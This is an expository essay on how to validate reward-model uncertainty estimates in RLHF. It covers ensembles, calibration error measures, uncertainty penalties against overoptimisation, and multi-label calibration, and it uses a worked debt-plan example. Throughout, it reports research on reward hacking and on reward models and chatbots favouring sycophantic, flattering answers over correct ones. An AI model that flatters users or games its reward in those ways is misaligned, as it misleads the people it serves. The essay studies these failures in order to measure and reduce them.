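# Validating Reward-Model Uncertainty Without Ground Truth About Human Values

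## What a reward model's uncertainty could be about

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems use it as a stand-in for human judgement. People compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is the weak point because it learns from a small sample of choices and then has to score many responses unlike any in that sample.

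Some reward models therefore also output an estimate of how uncertain each score is. This estimate is hard to check because researchers have no record of human values to compare it with, whereas a forecaster's 70% chance of rain can be compared with the weather. They use substitutes instead: further human choices, a larger model's scores, or the same people's answers when asked again. What such a check can establish depends on what the uncertainty is about, and there are at least four possibilities.

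### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on preference labels, each of which records one person's (the rater's) choice between two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on chatbots. Somebody asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The rater chose the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more courteous. The label would be the same whether the rater chose it for being up to date or for its length and courtesy.

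To turn labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater picks A is

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. To build the reward model, the developer takes an ordinary language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. For each label, the training procedure computes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The result is small if the model gave the actual choice a high probability (0.31 at 73%) and large if it gave a low one (1.31 at 27%). The procedure then adjusts the model to lower the average. The training data never includes a rating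 of how good a response is.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction. The labels determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a score of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

The formula also represents any split among raters only as a gap between two rewards. If 60 raters in 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4, whether all 100 found the answers nearly equal or 60 strongly preferred A and 40 strongly preferred B. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and instead give each response a mean reward and a variance. Pairwise choices alone cannot determine these values either, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same factor leaves all the predicted choices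 unchanged. To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues need extra labels that record whether each response meets a low threshold and a high threshold. In their experiments, other reward models or language-model judges supply those labels, so the size of the spread does not come from the human choices.

### Attaching uncertainty to the score

The most common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble. The models start from different random values and sometimes learn from different samples of labels. Developers use the mean of their scores as the final score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so developers often keep one language model fixed and train several small scoring layers on top of it.

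*RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic study from ETH Zurich, compares ensembles with two methods that need less computation. A Bayesian last layer keeps a single scoring layer but gives its weights a bell-shaped probability distribution around the best-fitting values. For a response whose internal representation is the vector z, the uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H accumulates the differences between the paired responses in the training data. It is large when z points in a direction that the training comparisons hardly covered. Monte Carlo dropout scores the response many times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty.

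Comparisons don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores, which is harmless in a single model but causes trouble in an ensemble. Two members may agree on every comparison while one scores every response five points higher than the other. The standard deviation would then be large despite this agreement. For this reason, *RewardUQ* adds a training term that pulls scores towards zero.

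These methods aim at epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more or better evidence could reduce. Its counterpart is aleatoric uncertainty: the variation that remains even when one knows the label distribution, that is, the share of raters from a given pool who would choose each response. Write Y for the label (1 if the rater picks A, 0 otherwise) and θ for the parameters of the model. The standard decomposition is

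Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var(Y | θ)).

The first term, epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the candidate models differ in the probability they give to A. The second, aleatoric uncertainty, measures the randomness left within each model's prediction. If every member of an ensemble gives A 50%, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If half the members give A 95% and half give it 5%, the average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but about 0.20 of that is epistemic, and further labels could remove it.

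The Y in this equation is a preference label. *RewardUQ* explicitly assumes that one deterministic reward function lies behind all the labels and that the remaining variation is random noise. Such a model can represent two groups of raters with opposed values only as a single group whose labels vary at random.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the comparisons to which a model gives 70%, about 70% should turn out as predicted. Several scores measure calibration, and all of them require an observed outcome. Calibration alone does not make a model useful, since a model that gave 50% to every pair, with the order of the two responses shuffled, would be perfectly calibrated.

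### Four targets and one example

Suppose a man sends a chatbot his plan for clearing a credit-card debt within a year. He is proud of it and asks whether it will work. It will not, because he has left out the interest. Answer A is long and agrees with him, praising his discipline and going through the plan month by month. Answer B tells him about the interest in two sentences. The figures for this case are invented.

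The narrowest thing a reward model could be uncertain about is the next label, meaning which answer the next rater will pick. If 60% of the rater pool would pick answer A and 40% would pick B, a model that doesn't know who the rater is can do no better than give A a probability of 60%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the label.

The label distribution is the 60% share for A, and the model could be almost certain about it. Ten thousand labels on this one pair would reduce the sampling error on that share to half a percentage point, but the next label would be as hard to predict as before. A developer who reads "very low uncertainty" off such a model and concludes that raters will reliably choose A has mistaken an estimate about the whole pool for a prediction about each rater.

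A share also depends on the pool it is taken from, and for flattery it varies a good deal between pools. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how far the responses in three preference datasets validated what the user had claimed. It then calculated a margin, which is how often the chosen response was the more validating one minus how often it was the less validating one. Across all claims, the margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. On invalid claims about morals and personal conflicts, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for flattery assumed in the debt example therefore exists in some pools, is weak on average,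 and is absent or reversed in others.

A reward model can have biases that its raters don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them wordier, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more list-like while keeping the rest the same, then collected human votes on the pairs. The models they tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the exaggerated features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. This is label-prediction error, the gap between what the model predicts and what raters choose. New labels reveal this error, but if raters also choose the flattering answer, new labels will match the model's predictions.

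Suppose someone now explains the interest to the raters and gives them time to work through the plan, and 90% of them choose B. That is their considered judgement, meaning what they would choose with relevant information, time and reflection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists a similar target, informed preferences, among the possible goals for AI. A reward model that puts A at 60%, give or take half a point, is right about the pool and confidently wrong about this third target. More labels from the same pool would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

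It is harder to say how wide this gap is in practice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) wrote answers to people who held a misconception. Some answers agreed persuasively, and others corrected the mistake and explained it. Crowdworkers without internet access mostly chose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, and above an explained correction 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. The agreeing answers were hard to beat because they were the best of 4,096 attempts as ranked by another reward model, but the comparison with bare corrections is still relevant because answer B is one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's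 error, the average reward for endorsing the error exceeds the average reward for correcting it.

People can like an answer that does them no good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. Those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict rated them as higher in quality and trusted the model more. In the live-chat experiment, they were also about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. From these measures of distorted judgement, we can reasonably guess, but not conclude, that the participants would have chosen differently on reflection.

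A label may also not reflect a preference the rater actually held. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is in front of them. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Agreement among raters is a poor safeguard because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, shared working conditions may bias them all in the same direction.

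The last target is what is in fact valuable. Suppose the man learns about the interest, thinks it over for a week, and still wants answer A, because he cares more about feeling competent than about getting out of debt. High confidence in A would then be right about his considered judgement but may be wrong about what is good for him. Gabriel observes that full information and clear reasoning are compatible with any end, including ends that harm oneself or other people. The third and fourth targets coincide here if well-being consists in getting what one would want when informed, but they can differ if it includes goods such as security whether or not a person wants them. Value error, the gap between the reward model's score and what the people concerned value, is therefore undefined until someone specifies an account of value. Some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about value to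 be uncertain about. Gabriel thinks that in practice AI would have to align with some set of beliefs about value, whatever the truth is.

### What happens to the number in use

What the uncertainty estimate measures matters because developers feed it back into training. In the usual set-up, the chatbot learns to maximise its average score minus β times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the chatbot it started as. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The smaller β is, the further the chatbot can move from its starting point to raise its score, and at some point quality by the intended standard falls while the score keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation, and a common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain.

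Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the penalty should be. They replace the single score of a response with a distribution p, with mean μ and variance σ². Then they imagine an adversary who may swap p for a worse distribution Q but pays β for each unit of divergence between the two. The reward to use in training is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

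min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

When p is a normal distribution, the right-hand side comes to

μ − σ²/2β.

A smaller β constrains the adversary less and puts a larger penalty on the mean score. As β grows, the penalty disappears, leaving only the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, the exact expression (the one with the logarithm) approaches the lowest score that any ensemble member gives, while the normal-distribution version can fall below every score in the ensemble. Practitioners already used the mean, the minimum, and the mean less a hand-tuned multiple of the variance, and the derivation recovers these as limits or approximations.

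The derived form still leaves something to tune. The penalty for changing the chatbot and the penalty on the adversary are separate quantities, which Hahami and colleagues set equal "for simplicity". The minus sign is also a choice, because without the adversary, averaging over the uncertainty by Bayes' rule leads through nearly the same algebra to μ + σ²/2β, which adds a bonus for uncertainty.

A small number of models also gives an imprecise estimate of σ². For normally distributed scores from K models, the relative standard error of the variance estimate is √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for five models. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 models.

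To apply the formula to the debt plan, suppose the ensemble's mean score is 2.0 for A and 1.6 for B, the gap that corresponds to 60%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises evidence that longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen ones in preference data. So suppose also that the five models learned from many long, warm answers and few two-sentence corrections. Their scores agree closely for A (σ = 0.2) and vary more for B (σ = 0.4). With β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, and A's lead grows from 0.4 to 1.0. (With a 71% error, B's penalty could easily have been 0.2 or 1.4.) A precaution against bad rewards has pushed the chatbot towards flattery. Nothing malfunctioned, but the developer took the spread, which was a fair indication of where labels were scarce, as an indication of where the reward was wrong.

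*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards when the models in an ensemble disagree and when annotators disagree. The paper states the assumption this requires, which is that some function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the error in the reward. Flattery that most raters like and all five models in the ensemble score highly would violate this assumption, since both measures of uncertainty would be small but the error would not. Better statistics would not obviously help. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives its estimates a coverage guarantee before using them in training, but such a guarantee applies only to the quantity recorded in the calibration data. If the data are preference labels, the guarantee covers only preference labels.

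Hahami and colleagues note that the variance is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty. But that uncertainty could be about the next label, the pool's split, what people would choose on reflection, or what is worth choosing, and the standard deviation of five scores doesn't show which of these it measures. Finding out requires comparing the estimate with an observable outcome, which raises the question of which of the four such an outcome can test.

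## Tests against held-out preference labels

Developers can observe preference labels more easily than any other outcome, so they set some labelled comparisons aside before training. After training, the reward model estimates the probability that the rater chose response A in each held-out pair. A single choice can't confirm or refute a probability of 70%, so developers group the pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with the share of its pairs in which the rater chose A.

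Suppose there are 1,000 held-out pairs. For 600 of them the model gave A about 60%, and raters chose A in 57%. For the other 400 it gave A about 90%, and raters chose A in 75%. The gaps are 3 and 15 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group, which here is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.078. In general,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |P(Bₘ) − p(Bₘ)|,

where Bₘ is a group of pairs, n is the total number of pairs, P(Bₘ) is the observed share and p(Bₘ) is the average prediction.

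Preference datasets usually store each pair as "chosen" and "rejected". If A always stands for the chosen response, A wins every time, and only a model that is certain and right about every pair can have an ECE of zero. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) and *RewardUQ* therefore enter each pair twice, once in each order and with opposite outcomes. A model that always predicts 50% then has an ECE of zero, so the ECE should be reported with the model's accuracy.

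The formula also doesn't use an uncertainty estimate, such as an ensemble's standard deviation. It computes the prediction p from the difference between two mean scores, so an ensemble can have a low ECE even if its standard deviation is useless.

### An early result and its conditions

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran an early version of the test on Anthropic's reward models. For held-out pairs, they plotted how often a model agreed with the crowdworker's ranking against the gap between the model's two scores, and compared the result with the Bradley-Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

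From this they concluded that if a chatbot reaches a given reward, people will prefer it to a reference model at a predictable rate. They said this holds only if the crowdworkers represent the chatbot's users and its scores stay within the range the calibration study covered. Training can push scores beyond that range because it is meant to raise them. Even among the held-out pairs, accuracy fell when Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses scored highly. Such responses are harder to tell apart, and the training data contain fewer of them.

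The first condition also matters in practice. On about 320 held-out comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers. A model calibrated to one group's labels may not be calibrated to the other's.

Bai and colleagues also tested their models on a separate set of comparisons, written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models did well, with 86% accuracy, but three of their errors were confident. In each case, the assistant admitted ignorance in the better response, while the worse response was polished and subtly misleading. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. The other response explains the Electoral College fluently but gives the total number of electors as 270 (there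 are 538) and the number needed to win as 250 (it is 270). The reward models strongly preferred the second response. Bai and colleagues suggest that it was unlike the training data because a researcher wrote it, while language models wrote all the training responses. That may fully explain the error, but if hurried crowdworkers would also choose the fluent answer, collecting more of their labels would only have confirmed the models' preference.

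### Checking the bounds

To test the uncertainty estimate itself, the measure has to include it. *RewardUQ* puts an interval around each mean score r, extending β times the uncertainty u in both directions. The lowest plausible probability that A wins then combines the bottom of A's interval with the top of B's:

p_low = σ( [r(A) − β·u(A)] − [r(B) + β·u(B)] ).

The upper bound does the reverse. If both responses have the same mean score, with u = 0.5 and β = 2, the bounds are 12% and 88%.

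The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) groups the pairs by their lower bounds and computes

EBCE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · max( p_low(Bₘ) − P(Bₘ), 0 ).

In a mirrored set, the upper bound for A is one minus the lower bound for B, so the same figure covers both bounds.

The maximum makes the penalty one-sided. If the lower bounds in a group average 65% and raters choose A in 60% of the pairs, the group's error is five points. If the lower bounds average 55%, or even 5%, the error is zero. A model that gave every pair bounds of 0% and 100% would therefore have zero error. The researcher also chooses the width of the bounds by setting β. *RewardUQ* sets β to 2 for ensembles of scoring layers and for dropout, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer.

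Averaging also hides errors. Suppose the lower bound on the probability that raters prefer response A is 65% for every pair in a group. Raters would choose A 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 50% of the time in the other half. The group average is 70%, so the bound passes the test even though it is wrong for half of the pairs. Collecting several labels per pair would reveal this, but most datasets have only one.

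A useful baseline for judging the size of the EBCE is a model that reports no uncertainty, so that both bounds equal its prediction. In a mirrored set, every overestimate for A is an equal underestimate for B, and the EBCE counts only the overestimates, so it is half the ECE. If such a model had an ECE of 0.02, its EBCE would be 0.01.

*RewardUQ* discourages needlessly wide bounds with a separate ranking score. A prediction counts as confident if the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let w be the model's accuracy, CT the share of all pairs on which it is confident and agrees with the label, and CF the share on which it is confident and disagrees. The score is

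CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Infinitely wide bounds now score zero, but well-placed uncertainty raises the score only slightly. A model with 80% accuracy that reports no uncertainty scores 0.40. A model with the same accuracy that is unconfident about nine-tenths of its errors and half of its correct predictions scores 0.42. A prediction counts as correct here if it agrees with the label.

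### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* uses these measures to compare four ways of estimating uncertainty. The first is an ensemble of 20 small scoring networks on top of a frozen language model. The second is an ensemble of eight sets of adapters, small add-on weights that adjust every layer of the language model. The third is the Bayesian last layer, and the fourth is a version of Monte Carlo dropout that derives its scores from the probabilities a fine-tuned chatbot gives each response.

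The researchers started from either Qwen 3, a family of general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or reward models that Skywork had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained these models on three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork's preference data (77,000) and the data for the Tulu 3 chatbot (273,000). They chose the training settings on a held-out part of UltraFeedback, whose rankings come from an AI model, not people. Among the settings that kept the ECE under 0.05 and the bound error under 0.01, they picked those with the best ranking score. They ran the final evaluation on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

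The paper examined calibration in detail for two models, Qwen 3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and all the methods had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01 for both. Across all runs, the bound error was typically below 0.04, but it spiked sharply for the ensemble of scoring networks on the 32-billion-parameter model. No method was consistently best. The Bayesian last layer had the best ranking score in most settings but scored lower than the ensemble of scoring networks on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method, and the methods that leave the language model frozen gained most from starting with a Skywork reward model. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to the larger models' overconfidence.

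For a developer choosing a method, this is useful evidence that much earlier work started from the wrong base model, but weaker evidence that the uncertainty estimates are good. The four methods produce their spread in very different ways, yet their calibration looked about the same. They may all estimate epistemic uncertainty well, but it seems at least as likely that the test is too lenient to separate them, because the penalty is one-sided, the width is adjustable, and a selection step had already discarded settings with a high bound error.

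### What counts as the right answer

On benchmarks of this kind, the label is usually a fixed verdict on which response is better. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. They excluded a category in which several responses can be correct. They converted the four scores into probabilities that sum to one, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists, and checked how often responses with a given probability were correct.

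Across the Bradley-Terry models on the benchmark's leaderboard, better calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with higher accuracy. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence follows correctness less closely in mathematics because a small slip can make an answer wrong.

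*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the original RewardBench. Accuracy rose from 69.6% for a baseline to 90.9% for the best version of the paper's method, and the ECE fell from 26.7% to 5.2%. GPT-4o and human checkers verified the labels for this test.

Verified labels make a benchmark cleaner, but they also change what calibration means. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B on each of 100 pairs, and the benchmark lists A as correct every time. A model that assigns 60% to A matches the raters but has an ECE of 0.40, while a model that assigns 100% to A has an ECE of 0. So a reward model can improve its calibration on the benchmark while getting worse at representing how far people disagree. Neither calibration on the benchmark nor a match with the raters' split shows what those people would choose on reflection.

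### Worse labels, better calibration

Shen and colleagues lowered the ECE by flipping a random share of the training labels, so that the rejected response became the chosen one. On RewardBench, reward models trained on the original UltraFeedback labels had an ECE of 0.183, compared with 0.086 for those trained with 30% of the labels flipped. Accuracy fell only slightly. One of their models, Llama2-7B-chat, kept about 94% of its peak accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback labels.

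Some arithmetic explains both results. If a share p of the original labels favours A and a share f of all labels flips at random, the new share for A is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − 2f)p.

With f = 0.3 this is 0.3 + 0.4p. A unanimous 100% becomes 70%, and an even split stays at 50%. The response that was ahead stays ahead, so a model that learns the new shares ranks the pairs as before. But its predictions move towards 50%, as Shen and colleagues observed. That helps if the model was overconfident. Suppose it predicted 95% on pairs where it agreed with the benchmark 75% of the time. After the flipping it predicts 68%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 7.

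The noise made the model less confident in all its predictions, which happened to offset its existing overconfidence. It did not make the model better at identifying which predictions were uncertain. When half the labels are flipped, the predictions move close to 50% and the calibration error nearly disappears, even though the labels no longer contain any information.

*WildReward* (2026) converts the gap between two scores into a confidence, σ(a × gap + b), using a method called Platt scaling. It fits a and b on half of a benchmark and measures the ECE on the other half, so the test labels are not used in the fit. This is a sensible way to turn scores into probabilities. But as long as a is positive, pairs with a larger gap still get a higher confidence, so the model is no better than before at distinguishing its reliable predictions from its doubtful ones. The fit also applies only to labels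 like those in the benchmark.

### Ten heads compared with one another

A standard deviation might still be informative even if calibration scores can't show it. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, claim that disagreement in their ensemble reflects "meaningful variance in learned preferences, rather than superficial noise". They trained one reward model, based on the small language model Gemma-2B, on about 50,000 preference pairs. Then they froze the language model, added nine more scoring layers (called heads), and trained only the ten heads. The variance of the ten scores for each preferred response averaged above 4 in each of the four parts of RewardBench. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of two points, which is a large gap on the Bradley-Terry scale.

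Some of this could come from differences in overall level between the heads, so Banerjee and colleagues also computed the variance of the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses, where constant offsets cancel out. This variance was still substantial.

This rules out constant offsets but very little else. One head might multiply all the scores of another by three, and the differences would then vary a good deal between the two even though both heads ranked every pair identically. Random initialisation may also explain part of the disagreement if the added heads used a common default, which starts each weight in a layer of this size between −0.022 and 0.022. Training could move each weight by only roughly 0.01, because the heads trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 that decayed over time.

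This analysis compared the heads only with one another. Testing whether their disagreement is informative would require sorting the pairs by disagreement and checking whether the ensemble contradicts the label more often where disagreement is high. RewardBench has the labels needed for this test, and Gleave and Irving compared an ensemble's spread with its errors in 2022. Even a good result would show only that disagreement tracks errors in predicting labels. All ten heads also use the same frozen representation of the text as input. If that representation encodes flattering answers much like good ones, the heads can agree closely and still make the same error.

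### A perfect score and a wrong answer

A reward model can pass all these tests and still be far from accurate about values. In a hypothetical set of answer pairs, raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time. Their considered judgement, the rate at which they would choose it with more time and information, is 40%. The reward model predicts 70%, with bounds of 68% and 72%.

On a large held-out set, raters choose the longer answer in 70% of the pairs. The ECE and the bound error against these labels are both zero. But the prediction is 30 points too high when measured against considered judgement, and even the nearest bound is off by 28 points.

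More data from the same raters makes the problem slightly worse. Bounds of 68% and 72% are roughly the 95% sampling interval for 2,000 labels. With 200,000 labels, the interval shrinks to a tenth of that width, between 69.8% and 70.2%, but the value error stays the same, so the nearest bound misses by 29.8 points instead of 28.

Two rival models do worse on the tests than the first model. One predicts 40%, with bounds of 38% and 42%, which matches considered judgement. Its ECE is 0.30 and its bound error is 0.14, so a developer would reject it. The other predicts 70%, with bounds of 38% and 90%, which include both the 70% in the labels and the 40% from considered judgement. Its calibration errors are zero, like the first model's. But its bounds also include 50%, so none of its predictions count as confident, and its ranking score in *RewardUQ* is zero. The first model scores 0.24, so a developer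 who follows the ranking would pick it even though its narrow bounds exclude the considered judgement.

A defender of held-out tests can accept all of this and still think them indispensable, because labels are evidence about values, even if imperfect. The rater who preferred the up-to-date answer about South Africa's president would presumably prefer it on reflection too. Held-out labels are easy to obtain, and they expose gross errors. If a model's predictions carry 95% confidence but match its own raters' labels 75% of the time, its uncertainty estimates are wrong where evidence is most plentiful. There is then little reason to trust its bounds on questions where labels are scarce or misleading.

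This seems to me a good reason to reject most models that fail, but the model that predicted 40% is a difficult case because it failed by being right about considered judgement. The defender's best reply is that an accurate model of the raters would contain both 40% for what they would choose on reflection and 30 points for the effect of length on a hurried choice. It would then predict 70% for the next label and pass. That is a reasonable requirement, but a model that contains 70% for reflection and nothing for the effect of length predicts the same labels, and no number of held-out choices from these raters would distinguish between the two.

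## Tests with several labels for the same comparison

Suppose a reward model gives response A a 50% chance of winning in each of 1,000 held-out comparisons, and raters choose A in 500 of them. The model is calibrated whether every comparison splits the raters evenly or all raters would choose A in half of the comparisons and B in the other half. In the first case, the model's predictions match the label distribution exactly, while in the second they are off by 50 percentage points in every comparison.

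Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, make the same point with X-rays. If a model gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast, the scan may be ambiguous, or it may be clear to a doctor but unreadable to the model. With one label per item, both cases produce an even mix of labels, however large the test set is.

### Adding a second label

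Now a second rater, independent of the first, judges each of the 1,000 comparisons. If every comparison splits the raters evenly, the two labels will be AA, AB, BA and BB about 250 times each. If the raters are always unanimous, there will be about 500 AAs, 500 BBs and no mixed pairs.

To turn this into a measurement, let p be the share of raters who would choose A in a given comparison, and p̄ the average of p over the group. Two independent labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over the group, the rate of differing labels is d = 2(p̄ − E[p²]), so E[p²] = p̄ − d/2. The variance of p is E[p²] − p̄², which gives

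spread of true probabilities = p̄(1 − p̄) − d/2.

For the evenly split comparisons, d is 0.5 and the spread is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For the unanimous ones, d is 0 and the spread is 0.25, the largest possible value.

An ensemble's epistemic variance is an estimate of this same spread, so a developer can check it against the measured value. In the earlier example, an ensemble split between 95% and 5% for A had an epistemic variance of about 0.20. Suppose it splits this way on 2,000 comparisons. If two raters differ on 10% of them, the measured spread is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, which matches the ensemble's variance. If they differ on 46%, the spread is only 0.02 (with a standard error of about 0.006), so the ensemble's variance is about ten times too large. In that case, the members' average was close to the truth on nearly all the comparisons, even though the members disagreed.

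Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, introduced this use of two labels and built a training method on it. Their model predicts the first label, and then predicts the second after seeing the first. If it already has the right share, the first label is no help. If it doesn't, the first label is a useful hint, and the size of the improvement measures what the model was missing:

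p(A) × [p(A, given that the first label was A) − p(A)].

This is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the evenly split comparisons and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the unanimous ones, as before. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model with calibrated predictions for pairs of labels also has the correct mean and variance for the underlying shares. Ensembles do not have this guarantee. On a simple curve-fitting problem with plenty of data, all the members of an ensemble underfitted the same region, so the ensemble's curve was wrong there even though its estimated uncertainty was low.

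### Why a cleverer loss function is no substitute

Second labels cost money, so it would be convenient to train a model to output a measure of its own ignorance using ordinary single labels. For plain probabilities, a loss function called a proper scoring rule gives forecasters the lowest expected loss when they report the probability they believe. For example, if the loss is −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, a forecaster who believes the chance of A is 70% has an expected loss of 0.61 when saying 70% and 0.76 when saying 90%.

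Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether anything similar exists for second-order predictions, which spread probability over the possible values of the share itself. Let Q be the reported second-order prediction and L(Q, A) the loss if the label turns out to be A. The forecaster's expected loss is

p̄ · L(Q, A) + (1 − p̄) · L(Q, B).

The forecaster's beliefs enter this expression only through their average, p̄. One forecaster may be sure that the raters split evenly, while another may think that they are unanimous but give even odds on which option they prefer. Both have p̄ = 0.5, so any given report has the same expected loss for both, and the same report is best for both. Their honest reports differ, so no loss function can reward both for honesty. A loss function can score only the average, but then forecasters gain nothing by reporting the spread honestly.

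Bengs and colleagues' theorems cover two broad classes of loss function, and they conclude more cautiously that there "seems to be" no loss of any kind that gets a network to represent its uncertainty accurately. Their result matters for methods that train a network to output a second-order distribution directly from single labels. These methods typically use a loss that combines a term for fitting the labels with a penalty that pulls the distribution towards a flat one. The reported uncertainty is too small if the penalty is weak and too large if it is strong, so it largely reflects the penalty strength the developer chose.

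They say the problem arises because the model predicts a distribution over shares, while the developer observes single labels, each of which is evidence only about a share. Fixing this would require a sample of shares, which they say cannot exist even in principle because each item has one fixed share. They conclude that second-order uncertainty needs a Bayesian prior.

Collecting two labels for each comparison avoids this problem by changing what is measured. Johnson and colleagues measure the spread across a group of items that the model treats alike, which is an ordinary frequency. The result describes only the group, so a developer who wants to know how uncertain to be about one particular debt plan still has to assume that its comparison is typical of those with the same prediction.

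### More than two labels

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method to any number k of independent labels per item. For each comparison, the model assigns a probability to every possible count of A labels among the k labels (0, 1 or 2 when k = 2). The model is k-th order calibrated if, among comparisons with the same prediction, the counts occur at the predicted rates. Ordinary calibration is the case k = 1, and the two-label method tests the case k = 2.

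Extra labels help because a mean and a variance don't fix the shape of a distribution. In one hypothetical group of comparisons, 30% of raters prefer A in half the comparisons and 70% prefer A in the other half. In a second group, raters are evenly split on 84% of comparisons, unanimous for A on 8% and unanimous for B on 8%. Both groups have a mean share for A of 50% and a variance of 0.04. In both, two randomly chosen raters disagree on 42% of comparisons, and three are unanimous on 37%. The groups differ only when there are at least four raters per comparison, with four being unanimous on 24.8% of comparisons in the first group and 26.5% in the second. The difference matters to a developer because a prediction of 50% is never more than 20 points off in the first group but is 50 points off for 16% of comparisons in the second.

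k-th order calibration gives the first k moments of the true shares in each group (the average of p, of p², and so on up to pᵏ). As k grows, the predicted distribution of shares approaches the true one, with an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then matches the real average disagreement among raters in the group, and the proof requires no assumptions about how the data arose. Two labels per item are enough if the measure of disagreement is 4p(1 − p), but Shannon entropy, the other common measure, needs more.

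A developer can also add this to a finished model by grouping comparisons according to the model's prediction, recording the counts of As in each group, and using those counts as the new prediction. With two labels per comparison, Ahdritz and colleagues' bound is about 1,000 comparisons per group for an error of at most 0.1 on their distance measure at 95% confidence.

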